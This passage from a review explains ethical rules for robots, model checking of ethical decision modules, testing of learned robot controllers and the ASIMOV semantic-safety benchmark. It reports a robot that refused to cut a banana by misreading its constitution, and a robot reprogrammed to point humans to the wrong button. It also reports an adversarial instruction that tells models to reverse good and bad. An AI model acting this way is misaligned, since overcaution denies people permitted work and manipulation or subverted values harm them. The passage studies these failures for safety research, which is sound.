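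The main disagreement was over a rule for sharing patient data. The robot shares a patient's training or medical data on request, unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is unauthorised, in which case it refuses and explains why. An earlier version listed this exception as protecting autonomy because it depends on consent. One expert objected that it reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, but two others thought it did preserve autonomy. A fourth pointed out that the rule affects two people and that a principle might apply to only one of them. The final version follows the first expert's view and lists privacy for the patient and transparency towards the person asking.

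The robot would behave the same way under either interpretation, but the difference could matter when someone revises the rule. Suppose a patient wants the robot to give her results to her daughter, who is not on the authorised list. Her wish is a strong reason to relax the exception if its purpose is to protect her autonomy, but if its purpose is to comply with the law, someone has to find out what the law allows. The experts did not include a lawyer who could settle whether the exception was a legal one.

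The last expert suggested only minor changes, which may mean that the rules had improved or that this expert was easier to satisfy. All four experts had published research on SLEEC rules, so they were unlikely to question whether rules were the right approach.

### The objection that ethics cannot be specified

Alan Turing argued in 1950 that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because each exception may need exceptions of its own. In a rule that Troquard and colleagues analyse, a care robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. The rule might need another exception for when the user is undressed and distressed but there are builders outside the window. Calinescu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to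 determine when a set of rules is sufficient.

Moral disagreement is a further difficulty. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, observe that people may interpret the same value differently, and that its implications often emerge only when a system is in use. There is also no agreed way to validate a machine's ethics. An engineer can measure a robot's stopping distance, but has no similar way to measure whether it treated a patient with dignity. *Runtime Enforcement* counts the rehabilitation robot as behaving ethically when no rule requires a correction, which assumes that the rules are complete, an assumption that a critic who follows Turing would reject.

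The usual first reply is that a robot does not need a complete ethics. The nine rehabilitation rules cover only exercise, meals and requests for data, in one kind of building, for a robot with few abilities. This task is far smaller than the one Turing described, but a narrow set of rules can still go wrong, as it does for the patient who finishes ten repetitions with a sore knee.

Explicit exceptions also have an advantage over unwritten judgement, because other people can inspect and criticise them. Anyone can read the rule about falls and ask what happens to an unconscious person, although there is no guarantee that someone will.

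Developers can respond to moral disagreement by involving the people affected. The ALMI project chose its two uses, help with cooking and emergency calls, together with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Participants may still disagree, so Silva Junior and colleagues separate "hard" ethics, such as non-negotiable safety constraints, from "soft" ethics, such as privacy and autonomy, where some compromise is possible.

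In one example, LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict between rules for a wearable health monitor. If a patient switched to partial monitoring while the device was tracking them outdoors, the new consent settings would forbid the tracking that another rule required. The patient, doctors and designers would have to decide whether privacy or medical monitoring should come first.

Teams can also revise rules as they learn more, and the rehabilitation robot's software can load new rules while the robot is running. Revision is a good way to deal with implications that appear only in use, although a team may not discover that a rule needs correcting until someone has been harmed.

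These replies answer the point about context better than the point about disagreement, and none of them provides an independent test of whether a rule is right. An ethical requirement is best understood as a record of what particular people decided for a particular robot. Verification can show that the robot follows that decision, which is useful even when others would have decided differently. When the people involved do not reach a decision, Calinescu and colleagues treat cancelling the project as a valid result, as they do when the rules require abilities that nobody can build or afford.

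## Proving properties of a robot's ethical decisions

Engineers can test whether a robot meets an agreed ethical requirement, but only in some of the situations that might arise. Formal verification covers every situation in a model of the robot. Researchers in robot ethics have mostly done this by model checking, an automatic search through all the states that the model can reach.

### How model checking works

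A state is a snapshot of everything the model records, and a transition is a possible step from one state to another. Suppose an engineer wants to check child-minder mode in RoboTed, the imaginary teddy bear. A very small model could have four states:

- **Off:** the parents cannot listen.
- **Announced:** the parents can listen, and RoboTed has told the child so.
- **Interrupted:** the Wi-Fi has failed, so the parents cannot listen for now.
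- **Unannounced:** the parents can listen, but RoboTed has not told the child.

The parents can switch RoboTed from Off to Announced, and back to Off from any other state. If the Wi-Fi fails, RoboTed moves from Announced to Interrupted. It should announce the mode again when the connection returns, but a fault takes it to Unannounced instead.

The engineer also has to write the requirement in a form that a computer can process. Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, including □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The requirement that the parents can never listen without the child being told becomes:

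□(listening → announced)

The model checker starts from Off and follows every transition, recording the states it has visited. When it reaches Unannounced, it reports a violation and prints the route: Off, Announced, Interrupted, Unannounced. This route, called a counterexample, shows the engineer how the fault arises. If the engineer corrects the program so that it goes from Interrupted back to Announced, the next search visits all three reachable states and finds no violation. This proves that the model has the property.

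A property with "eventually" needs a different kind of counterexample. The formula □(listening → ◇off) requires that whenever the parents can listen, the mode eventually ends. No single state can refute it, because the mode might still end later, so the model checker looks for a loop that never reaches Off. It finds one even in the corrected model, where the Wi-Fi could keep failing and returning forever while the parents leave the mode on. The engineer could add a timer or assume that parents always switch the mode off eventually, but a proof that relied on this assumption would not apply to parents who forgot. Farrell and colleagues explain that many specifications have this structure, in which the system guarantees one thing provided that another holds.

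Real models are much larger. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 20 such facts can produce more than a million. Engineers call this "state explosion", and it forces them to leave things out of their models.

### Why researchers separate the ethical decisions

A robot's motors, cameras and surroundings vary continuously, so nobody can search all the states of the complete system. Researchers usually put the ethical decisions in a separate component and verify that. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the main reason, which is that engineers can check such a component independently of the rest of the controller. The component makes a limited number of distinct choices, which suits model checking, and people can read its rules.

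The component is often a "belief-desire-intention" agent, a program that stores statements about the world, called beliefs, and chooses actions by applying rules to them. A belief, such as "the person is close to danger", may be false. Michael Fisher told a workshop in 2015 that by verifying the agent, engineers verify what the robot tries to do and why, but not what it does.

Other fields separate components for similar reasons. Farrell and colleagues describe a design for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, in which a safety system runs alongside the control system and is physically independent of it.

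Early proposals for robot ethics let the separate component veto the robot's plans. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, proposed an "ethical governor" that blocks plans if they break ethical constraints. Bremner and colleagues argue that the component should also be able to propose actions, because a robot that only avoids doing harm could stand by while someone walked into danger.

The separation has a drawback, because someone must decide which choices count as ethical. For example, choosing a route to the kitchen looks like a navigation problem for Ari, the home assistant robot, but it also affects privacy if the route passes an open bathroom door.

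### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine" that can propose a rescue. The engine simulates each possible next action and estimates what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby.

Their example is a person walking towards a hole in the ground. The engine gives each predicted outcome a danger score: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot has four possible actions:

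| Robot's action | Robot's score | Person's score | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the consequence engine selects actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the actions that are least dangerous for the person. Here it selects "ahead right", so that the robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole, whereas a robot that considered only its own safety would stand still or go left.

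This is a narrow kind of ethics. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* is suitably modest in describing such a robot as able to attend to one kind of moral consideration, consequences. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the robot can choose the right action all things considered.

### The 2015 proof

The original engine was a Python program closely tied to the rest of the robot's control software. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt it so that they could use AJPF, a model checker that explores every possible execution of an agent program running in Java. The new engine filters the available actions by priority:

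1. For each action, add up the scores of the outcomes predicted for people. Keep only the actions with the lowest total.
2. Among those, keep only the actions with the lowest total for the robot.

The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. If A is the set of available actions and p(a) is the people's total for action a, step 1 keeps the set

A₁ = {a ∈ A : p(a) ≤ p(b) for every b in A}

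and step 2 does the same to A₁ with the robot's totals. In the example, step 1 leaves only "ahead right", because 4 is lower than 10. If everyone is safe whatever the robot does, step 1 removes nothing and the robot's own safety decides.

Dennis and colleagues checked the engine without tying it to a particular place. They gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and allowed each action any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person has a collision, and the robot has a collision. Each action therefore had 16 possible predictions, and the model checker explored all 16⁴ (65,536) combinations for the four actions.

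Let Sel(a) mean that the engine has selected action a, and let Fall(a) mean that the engine predicts the person will fall if the robot does a. The main property is then:

□((Sel(a₁) ∧ Fall(a₁)) → (Fall(a₂) ∧ Fall(a₃) ∧ Fall(a₄)))

The engine only selects an action that it predicts will let the person fall if it predicts the same for every alternative. Dennis and colleagues proved similar properties for the other outcomes. For example, the engine only selects an action in which the robot falls if every alternative involves the person falling or having a collision, or the robot falling.

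An engine that never selected anything would also satisfy these formulas, since they only restrict what it may select. The filter avoids this problem because at least one action always has the lowest total.

A less obvious weakness of the scoring is that the engine would let one person fall to prevent three low-speed collisions, because a fall scores 10 and three collisions at 4 each add up to 12. The proof does not rule this out, because no action in it leads to more than one predicted collision involving people.

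Dennis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Because people have strict priority, even a small difference in the scores for people outweighs the destruction of the robot. The engine also rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. They consider this too simple for robots in homes, where privacy can conflict with a duty to report.

### The proof and the trials compared

Dennis and colleagues also tried the engine in a small simulated world, a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two people started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They used a model checker to prove that the robot always reached its goal, and that a person did not fall if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to them.

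It could not prove that nobody ever fell. PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, showed that one person never fell but the other fell with probability 0.71875.

Winfield and colleagues had already tested the original engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, with other e-pucks standing in for people. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Twice a second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions for the robot, looking ten seconds ahead. With one "human", the robot rescued it in every run.

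With two "humans" heading for the hole, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in about 14 runs. In one of these, the engine favoured neither "human", and the robot tried to reach both until it was too late to help either. Chance variations in starting time and position often broke the tie. If the engine detected one "human" in danger slightly earlier, the robot went to that one and sometimes had time for the other.

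| Result with two people or "humans" | Grid model | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one avoids the hole | 100% | About 58% |
| Both avoid the hole | About 28% | 9% |

These failures are consistent with the proof, which allows a fall when the engine predicts one for every available action, as happened on the grid. The robot could not detect any danger until the people moved, and by then it had gone to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. The hole was now between the robot and one of the people. If that person kept walking, no action could save them, so the engine broke no rule by failing to do so.

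The robot's mistake, if it was one, came earlier. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot recognise that a harmless move now will leave only bad options later. When the robot moved out of reach, nobody was in danger yet, so it broke no rule about responding to people in danger. Preventing such moves would take another requirement, such as staying within reach of anyone near the hole.

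The trials also tested different software from the rebuilt engine covered by the proof, and that engine never controlled a physical robot in this work. The physical robots ran the original program, which used "potential functions" to give each action a weighted score for approaching the goal or a "human" in danger. The 58% rescue rate is therefore evidence about the original program in one arena, and a perfect rate would not have confirmed the proof.

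The two columns of the table also measure different things. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, which let the robot cross the whole area in one step. The people behaved differently too, moving at random on the grid but steadily in the arena.

### The most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs"

A robot may have to weigh several ethical principles as well as the safety of several parties. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied this problem with an agent that controls an uncrewed aircraft, and proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, described a prototype that behaves unethically only when it has no option that is more ethical.

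The agent follows a ranked list of principles. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the list for an emergency landing, from most to least important: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, do not damage property. The agent favours plans that violate the fewest principles, taking account of how serious each violation is. It has up to four places to land:

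- An empty field, which violates nothing.
- An empty public road, which risks damage to property.
- A field with overhead power lines, which also risks damage to property.
- A field with people in it, which risks harm to people.

The model checker tried every combination of available sites. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available. Choosing the road violates the same principle as choosing the power lines, so the policy cannot rank one above the other, though a pilot might strongly prefer one.

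The qualification "to the best of its beliefs" is important. If the aircraft's camera misses a group of walkers in a field, the agent may believe the field is empty and land there. The proof would still hold, because the agent chose the best plan given the information it had.

### Verifying the software on a humanoid robot

The grid experiment had shown how hard it is to extract a faithful model from a program that mixes ethical reasoning with its other functions. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote a Python library for belief-desire-intention agents and software that automatically translates an agent's code into a model for AJPF. This reduced the risk that the verified model and the working program would differ.

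The system sits between the part of the robot that proposes tasks and the part that carries them out. A simulator predicts the result of each task, and a decision module ranks the results. If every task would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three points at which the robot could intercept that person. A recorder, the "ethical black box", logs the predictions and the reasoning so that investigators can reconstruct a decision.

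For a test code of ethics they used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they chose for familiarity rather than merit. A robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm, must obey people unless that conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. They verified a property for each law, which can be put as follows for a choice between two tasks:

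- If the module selects a task that puts the person in significant danger, the alternative would put them in greater danger.
- If it selects a task that is worse at carrying out the person's order, the alternative would put the person in more danger.
- If it selects a task that is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative would be worse for the person's safety or for carrying out the order.

Bremner and colleagues' model had 1,192 states with two tasks, and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, they stopped the search after a week.

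They also tried to prove that the module eventually selects one of the three tasks, but the model checker quickly found a counterexample. The test environment could supply any result for each comparison, so the results could be circular, with task 1 beating task 2, task 2 beating task 3 and task 3 beating task 1. No task was then best, so the module selected nothing.

Bremner and colleagues assumed that comparisons are never circular. This cut the model to 1,708,076 states, and all the proofs succeeded, taking roughly three days each. The assumption is reasonable for distances, which always form a consistent order. It would be riskier for a ranking based on majority votes among a patient's relatives, because such votes can be circular.

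They regard three tasks as enough because the planner adds three at a time. In the rescue trials, however, the module chose among five tasks (two objects the robot could walk to and three interception points), and nobody ran the search for five.

The trials used two NAO humanoid robots, one of which played the human. When the human ordered the robot to approach a dangerous object, the robot obeyed. When the human was also walking towards the object, the robot ignored the order, intercepted the human and then obeyed. The simulator misjudged walking times, so the robot arrived from the side instead of on the human's path. The rescue still worked because the robot revised its plan about once a second. Bremner and colleagues report one representative run for each of five experiments, so the results show that the system can work but don't provide a failure rate.

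The robot's ethical behaviour also depended partly on numbers that the proofs took as given. A task counted as dangerous if it brought someone within a set distance of the hazard, usually 1.5 metres. Setting a large distance for the robot's own danger would make it more inclined to protect itself. The three properties would hold with or without this change, so someone still has to judge which distance is right.

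### Checking whether the rules are the right ones

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth proving into two groups, which they liken to verification and validation. Some concern the implementation, such as whether the software always selects the least unethical option according to its own ethical theory. Others test the theory itself, such as whether the software reaches the right answer in a situation where people agree on what that is.

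They explain the need for the second group with the example of a smart home system that would not evacuate the house. The system controlled the lights and had to respond to a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One condition of the doctrine is that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one.

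The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and start an evacuation, for a total of +9. But people needed the lights on to see their way out, which made a consequence with a negative value the means to their safety. The doctrine forbade this, so the house did nothing useful.

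The software had applied the theory correctly, so proving the implementation correct would not have revealed the problem. Each entry in the model also looked sensible by itself. Dennis and Fisher argue that stakeholders could easily have approved the model, and that their approval is therefore no substitute for verification. Checking the scenario property that the house always attempts an evacuation in a fire, day or night, exposes the problem.

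The system's developers could not agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate result of having the lights on, which makes it a side effect of the evacuation rather than a means to it. Adjusting a model until it gives the expected answer is a little uncomfortable, since it suggests that the designers trust their intuition about fires more than the doctrine. They are surely right to do so in this case, but such an adjustment would be harder to justify where people disagree about the answer.

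### Recent work

Later researchers have applied formal methods to other descriptions of ethical decisions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) represents ethical decisions as Petri nets, mathematical diagrams in which tokens move between places to represent changes of state. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) extends model checking to the obligations of agents that learned their behaviour.

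In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose that formal ethical properties should guide an AI system both during its development and when it acts. Their program gives each property a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm and 50 for truthfulness. To compare two actions, it counts the properties each one violates at the highest priority and prefers the action with fewer violations. If the counts are equal, it repeats the comparison at the next priority down. Exceptions such as "lie if it saves a life" follow from this ordering and don't have to be written separately.

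This method avoids one fault of the consequence engine's totals. No number of violations at priority 90 can outweigh one at priority 100, so if falls had a higher priority than minor collisions, collisions could never add up to outweigh a fall. But the method is rigid, because a small risk to one life would outweigh serious injuries to any number of people.

If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its rules do not decide between them. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary choice would give a false impression of ethical certainty. Reporting the tie is sensible when there is time to ask someone, but the e-puck that hesitated between two "humans" would have done better to pick one at random.

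They also summarise other researchers' work, which adds obligation, permission and prohibition to temporal logic. Ghosh and Smith, for example, used model checking to study an uncrewed aircraft whose actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden, including when its surroundings change.

### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can verify a program, even in principle. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) summarises the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Proofs concern mathematical objects, but a running program is stored in the memory of a physical computer, so claiming a mathematical proof about it is a "category error" that confuses two kinds of knowledge.

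The e-puck's consequence engine ran on a laptop and sent its results over Wi-Fi. Proving a property of how the engine selected actions could not guarantee that the robot would receive those results or that its wheels would turn.

Paulson criticises Fetzer and describes how verification deals with such gaps. For example, a proof about a secure system usually assumes that its encryption is unbreakable. People must address each such assumption, but not necessarily by proof. An engineer could test the Wi-Fi and measure how often it fails. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On that reading, he objects to treating a proof as a guarantee about a machine, which careful verifiers do not do.

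People can still overstate these results when describing them. Writing about the Viper microprocessor in 1989, Avra Cohn warned that calling a device "verified" without qualification may imply that it cannot fail. Bremner and colleagues say they believe their system is "the first formally verified ethical robot", but limit this claim in a footnote to a simple laboratory scenario. More exactly, they verified how one module of the robot ranks two or three tasks, given any predictions about them that form a consistent order.

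### When the robot's beliefs are false

A proof about a robot's decisions also depends on the accuracy of the information behind them. Drechsler and Plump give the example of software that must not manipulate people. The software can check whether an action is labelled "manipulative", but something else has to apply that label. If emotional pressure is wrongly labelled as harmless, a decision to use it will be formally correct but ethically wrong.

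These systems make simple assumptions about people. Bremner and colleagues' simulator assumes that a person walks in a straight line to an object and doesn't know which objects are dangerous. The robot would therefore treat an engineer walking over to repair a dangerous object as unaware of the danger, and would get in the way. It would also ignore an order to move if obeying would let the engineer get closer. Every property would still hold, even though the robot was obstructing someone who knew what they were doing.

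Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, so they aim to show that it acts for the right reasons. This is useful after an accident. If the uncrewed aircraft landed among walkers and its software matched the verified model, investigators could set aside the possibility that the software ranked property above people and look first at the sensor data.

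The reply is less helpful before an accident, when someone has to decide whether to use the robot. A proof cannot show how often the robot's beliefs will be wrong. Finding that out requires tests of the sensors and the simulator where the robot will work.

### The "dark side" of ethical robots

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two NAO robots, one playing a human and the other an assistant. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant knew, and could go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

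Like the consequence engine, the assistant's software predicted the result of each action and gave it a value. Let q_h measure how good the result is for the "human" and q_e how good it is for the assistant. Changing one line of code produced three different robots:

- **Ethical (q = q_h):** when the "human" headed for the wrong button, the assistant pointed to the right one.
- **Competitive (q = q_e):** the assistant went to the correct button itself and disregarded the "human".
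- **Aggressive (q = −q_h):** when the "human" headed for the correct button, the assistant pointed to the wrong one.

Formal verification does not protect against a designer who wants an unethical robot. A model checker could prove just as rigorously that the aggressive assistant meets a malicious specification, such as always selecting the action with the worst predicted result for the "human".

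Verification helps against tampering by someone else. The altered assistant would fail a check against the original property, and the counterexample would show it pointing to the wrong button. Keeping the values in one readable line also makes a change easy to spot, but easy to make as well. Both safeguards depend on someone trustworthy checking the software actually installed in the robot.

The experiment makes the aggressive robot look somewhat more capable than it would be in practice, because the "human" always followed its advice. A person who lost a few times would probably stop listening. Vanderelst and Winfield also tested only one design, in which a single formula held all the values. Their general claim that anyone can turn an ethical robot's abilities to other purposes is still plausible, because helping and manipulating people both require predicting what they will do.

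Vanderelst and Winfield still support developing ethical robots. They consider a technical safeguard that requires a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops it from working if the confirmation fails. However, they doubt that this would deter determined designers or hackers. They conclude that preventing misuse is beyond engineering and requires regulation and legislation.

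## Testing robots whose behaviour is learned

The verified robots chose between a few actions using rules written by people. Many newer robots run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted during training. One example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). One of its models handles conversation and task planning, while another, a "vision-language-action" model, turns camera images and language into movements. Neither model is a set of rules that an engineer could read or give to a model checker.

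### Why the proofs do not carry over

A model checker needs a manageable number of cases to search. The consequence engine's proof covered 65,536 combinations of predictions, but a learned controller takes camera images as input. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

Specifying which images a proof should cover is also hard. An engineer might want to prove that Ari, the home assistant robot, never starts a video call while its user is undressed. That requires a formula that picks out every image of an undressed person from the pixel values. Nobody knows how to write one, which is largely why engineers train a network to recognise such images.

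Networks are also difficult to inspect. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off between written rules, which are often easier to understand and verify, and learning, which usually copes better with larger problems. BS 8611 advises assessors to consider why a robot acted, which is harder to establish without readable rules. Investigators can look up the relevant belief in a belief-desire-intention agent. A language model can generate a reason when asked, but that reason is just more generated text and may not describe what produced the action.

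Engineers can put written rules into a language model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a list a "constitution" in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. It resembles a set of SLEEC rules, but the model interprets the words anew each time it applies them. In a live demonstration, a model objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as a fragile item, which its constitution required it to protect. Engineers could not have predicted this interpretation by proving that the rules are consistent.

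Learned behaviour changes with further training. Parada reports that a version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new robot body within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Because this training alters the model's weights, a proof about the original model would not cover the adapted one.

### What engineers can still prove

Engineers can prove some properties of small networks. Suppose a simple network determines whether a robot stops for a person. It receives x₁, the share of the camera image that the person fills, and x₂, the person's distance on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates 2x₁ − x₂, and the robot stops if the result is above 0.4.

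An engineer can check a whole range of readings at once. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest possible value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The robot therefore stops for all of the infinitely many readings in that range. For larger networks, the engineer must repeat such calculations through many layers, and the estimated ranges tend to widen at each layer until they are too wide to prove anything. More exact methods avoid this but can take too long.

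Researchers have used formal methods on working systems. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Engineers verified the networks that label parts of its sonar images. Proofs about such networks often show that small changes to an image do not change the label. A network could have this property and still be wrong, for example by always labelling a sleeping person as a cushion.

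Engineers can also prove properties of conventional software placed between the learned model and the motors. For example, a layer that receives a requested speed v and passes on min(v, L) never exceeds the limit L, whatever speed the model requests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends enforcing force and speed limits, protective stops and permissions below the model, so that safety never depends on the model alone. Runtime monitors apply a similar idea to a wider range of behaviour.

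A layer of this kind could guarantee that RoboTed, the imaginary teddy bear, plays its announcement before it opens the microphone to parents, regardless of how its chatbot behaves. It could not guarantee that the chatbot never makes a child feel guilty, because the layer would need another network to detect guilt.

### Testing in simulation

Engineers have to test what they cannot prove, and simulation lets them do so without putting anyone at risk. Suppose Ari runs on a learned model and must not reveal its user's medical condition to visitors. A simulation-based test could work as follows:

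1. A test generator chooses a situation, such as a dim kitchen where the user is cooking with a neighbour. It may choose at random or concentrate on situations similar to earlier failures.
2. A simulator sends artificial images and sounds to Ari's software and moves a virtual robot according to the software's commands. Virtual people respond according to a script or a model of human behaviour.
3. Automatic checkers compare the run with the requirements. One might report a failure if Ari names a medicine while a visitor is within earshot.
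4. A coverage tool records what the tests have exercised, so that engineers can direct the generator towards the gaps.

Webster and colleagues tested handovers by the robot BERT 2 in a similar way. Farrell and colleagues also describe a simulated warehouse, built for an industrial robotics competition, where software checked the distance between a human operator and a robot hanging from the ceiling.

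The checkers have an advantage over a proof about the robot's decisions because they can use the simulator's record of where everyone is. If Ari mistakes the neighbour for a coat on a hook and announces the medication, the checker will report a failure, even though the decision may be correct given Ari's beliefs. Repeated tests can therefore estimate how often false beliefs lead to harm, at least in the simulated home.

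For ordinary software, engineers often measure test coverage as the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. This is not very informative for a neural network, which may perform the same sequence of calculations for every image, so that a single test can run nearly every line. A more informative measure is the share of possible situations that the tests include. With four rooms, five activities, three kinds of company and two levels of light, there are 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations, so tests that include 90 of them have 75% coverage.

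Random tests can miss rare situations. A situation that the generator produces on average once in 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000. Even full coverage would mean only that each listed combination came up at least once. If nobody listed hearing loss as a characteristic of the user, coverage could reach 100% without a single test of a user with hearing loss.

Simulations can also misrepresent the physical world. Farrell and colleagues summarise a project on catching space debris in which engineers checked 20 requirements for a robotic gripper in simulation and on a physical testbed. For some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation, the testbed revealed hardware limits. In ethical tests, simulated people are probably a larger source of error, because human reactions such as embarrassment are harder to simulate than the weight of a metal arm.

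### What a clean record supports

Suppose Ari passes all n of its tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% after 100 trials without a failure, and about 0.03% after 10,000. If Ari decides 20 times a day whether to interrupt someone, it makes 7,300 such decisions a year. A 3% failure rate would mean 219 mistakes in that time, and a 0.03% rate would mean about two.

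The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the trials are too few to show it. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million decisions would take about 3 million trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. Suppose engineers create 10,000 trials by slightly varying the furniture and lighting in 50 simulated rooms. If Ari always succeeds or always fails in a given room, those trials are only as informative as 50, and the bound is about 6%.

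The trials must also be a representative sample of the situations the robot will meet. Ten thousand trials without a failure, all with virtual users who hear well, give no bound on the failure rate for deaf users. Even with a representative sample, the bound applies only to the average failure rate. If that rate is 0.03%, every failure could be mistreatment of the same small group.

Strictly speaking, the test count restarts at zero after retraining, because the new version has no test record. If engineers train Ari on the tests it failed and then repeat those tests, passing them may show only that Ari has learned those particular tests.

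### The abilities of learned robots in late 2026

Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the type of task.

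Results varied widely by task. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, but only from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the right order. It succeeded 96% of the time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes the head of Apptronik, the robot's manufacturer, as saying that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line.

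DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, which makes the 96% success rate hard to interpret. The 95% upper bound on the robot's failure rate would be about 18% if it succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, but about 5% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

General-purpose AI models can also control robots. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on the safety of such robots, reports that the release of GPT-6 Astra has increased interest in this approach. Researchers consider it promising, although the robots are slow and costly to run and have limited dexterity.

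DeepMind's task tests measure skill, which makes ethics harder to test. If someone tells a robot to take away a patient's walking frame and the robot doesn't, it may have recognised that the instruction was wrong, or it may have failed to grip the frame. An evaluator has to distinguish the two cases, because a robot that only failed to grip the frame would do harm if it were more skilful.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

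A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing systems. Dangerous situations are hard to stage safely with real robots, so in many benchmarks a model judges an instruction without carrying it out. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one called ASIMOV to test "semantic safety", meaning common-sense limits such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

One part of the benchmark is built from ordinary scenes recorded by cameras on robots and on people's heads. A model suggested a change that would make each scene more hazardous, such as adding a small child, and an image generator drew the changed scene. The model then wrote instructions for a robot in that scene, some desirable and some not. For another part, a model turned injury reports from American hospitals into questions about everyday risks. A third part contains ethical dilemmas, many of them from science fiction.

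The validation set has 2,273 instructions, with 1,140 human labels. A model's score is the share of its answers that match people's judgements about whether an instruction is undesirable. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90% without a constitution.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether constitutions helped. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to treat good as bad while still obeying any constitution. The table gives its scores on the whole benchmark.

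| Rules given to the model | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The generated constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

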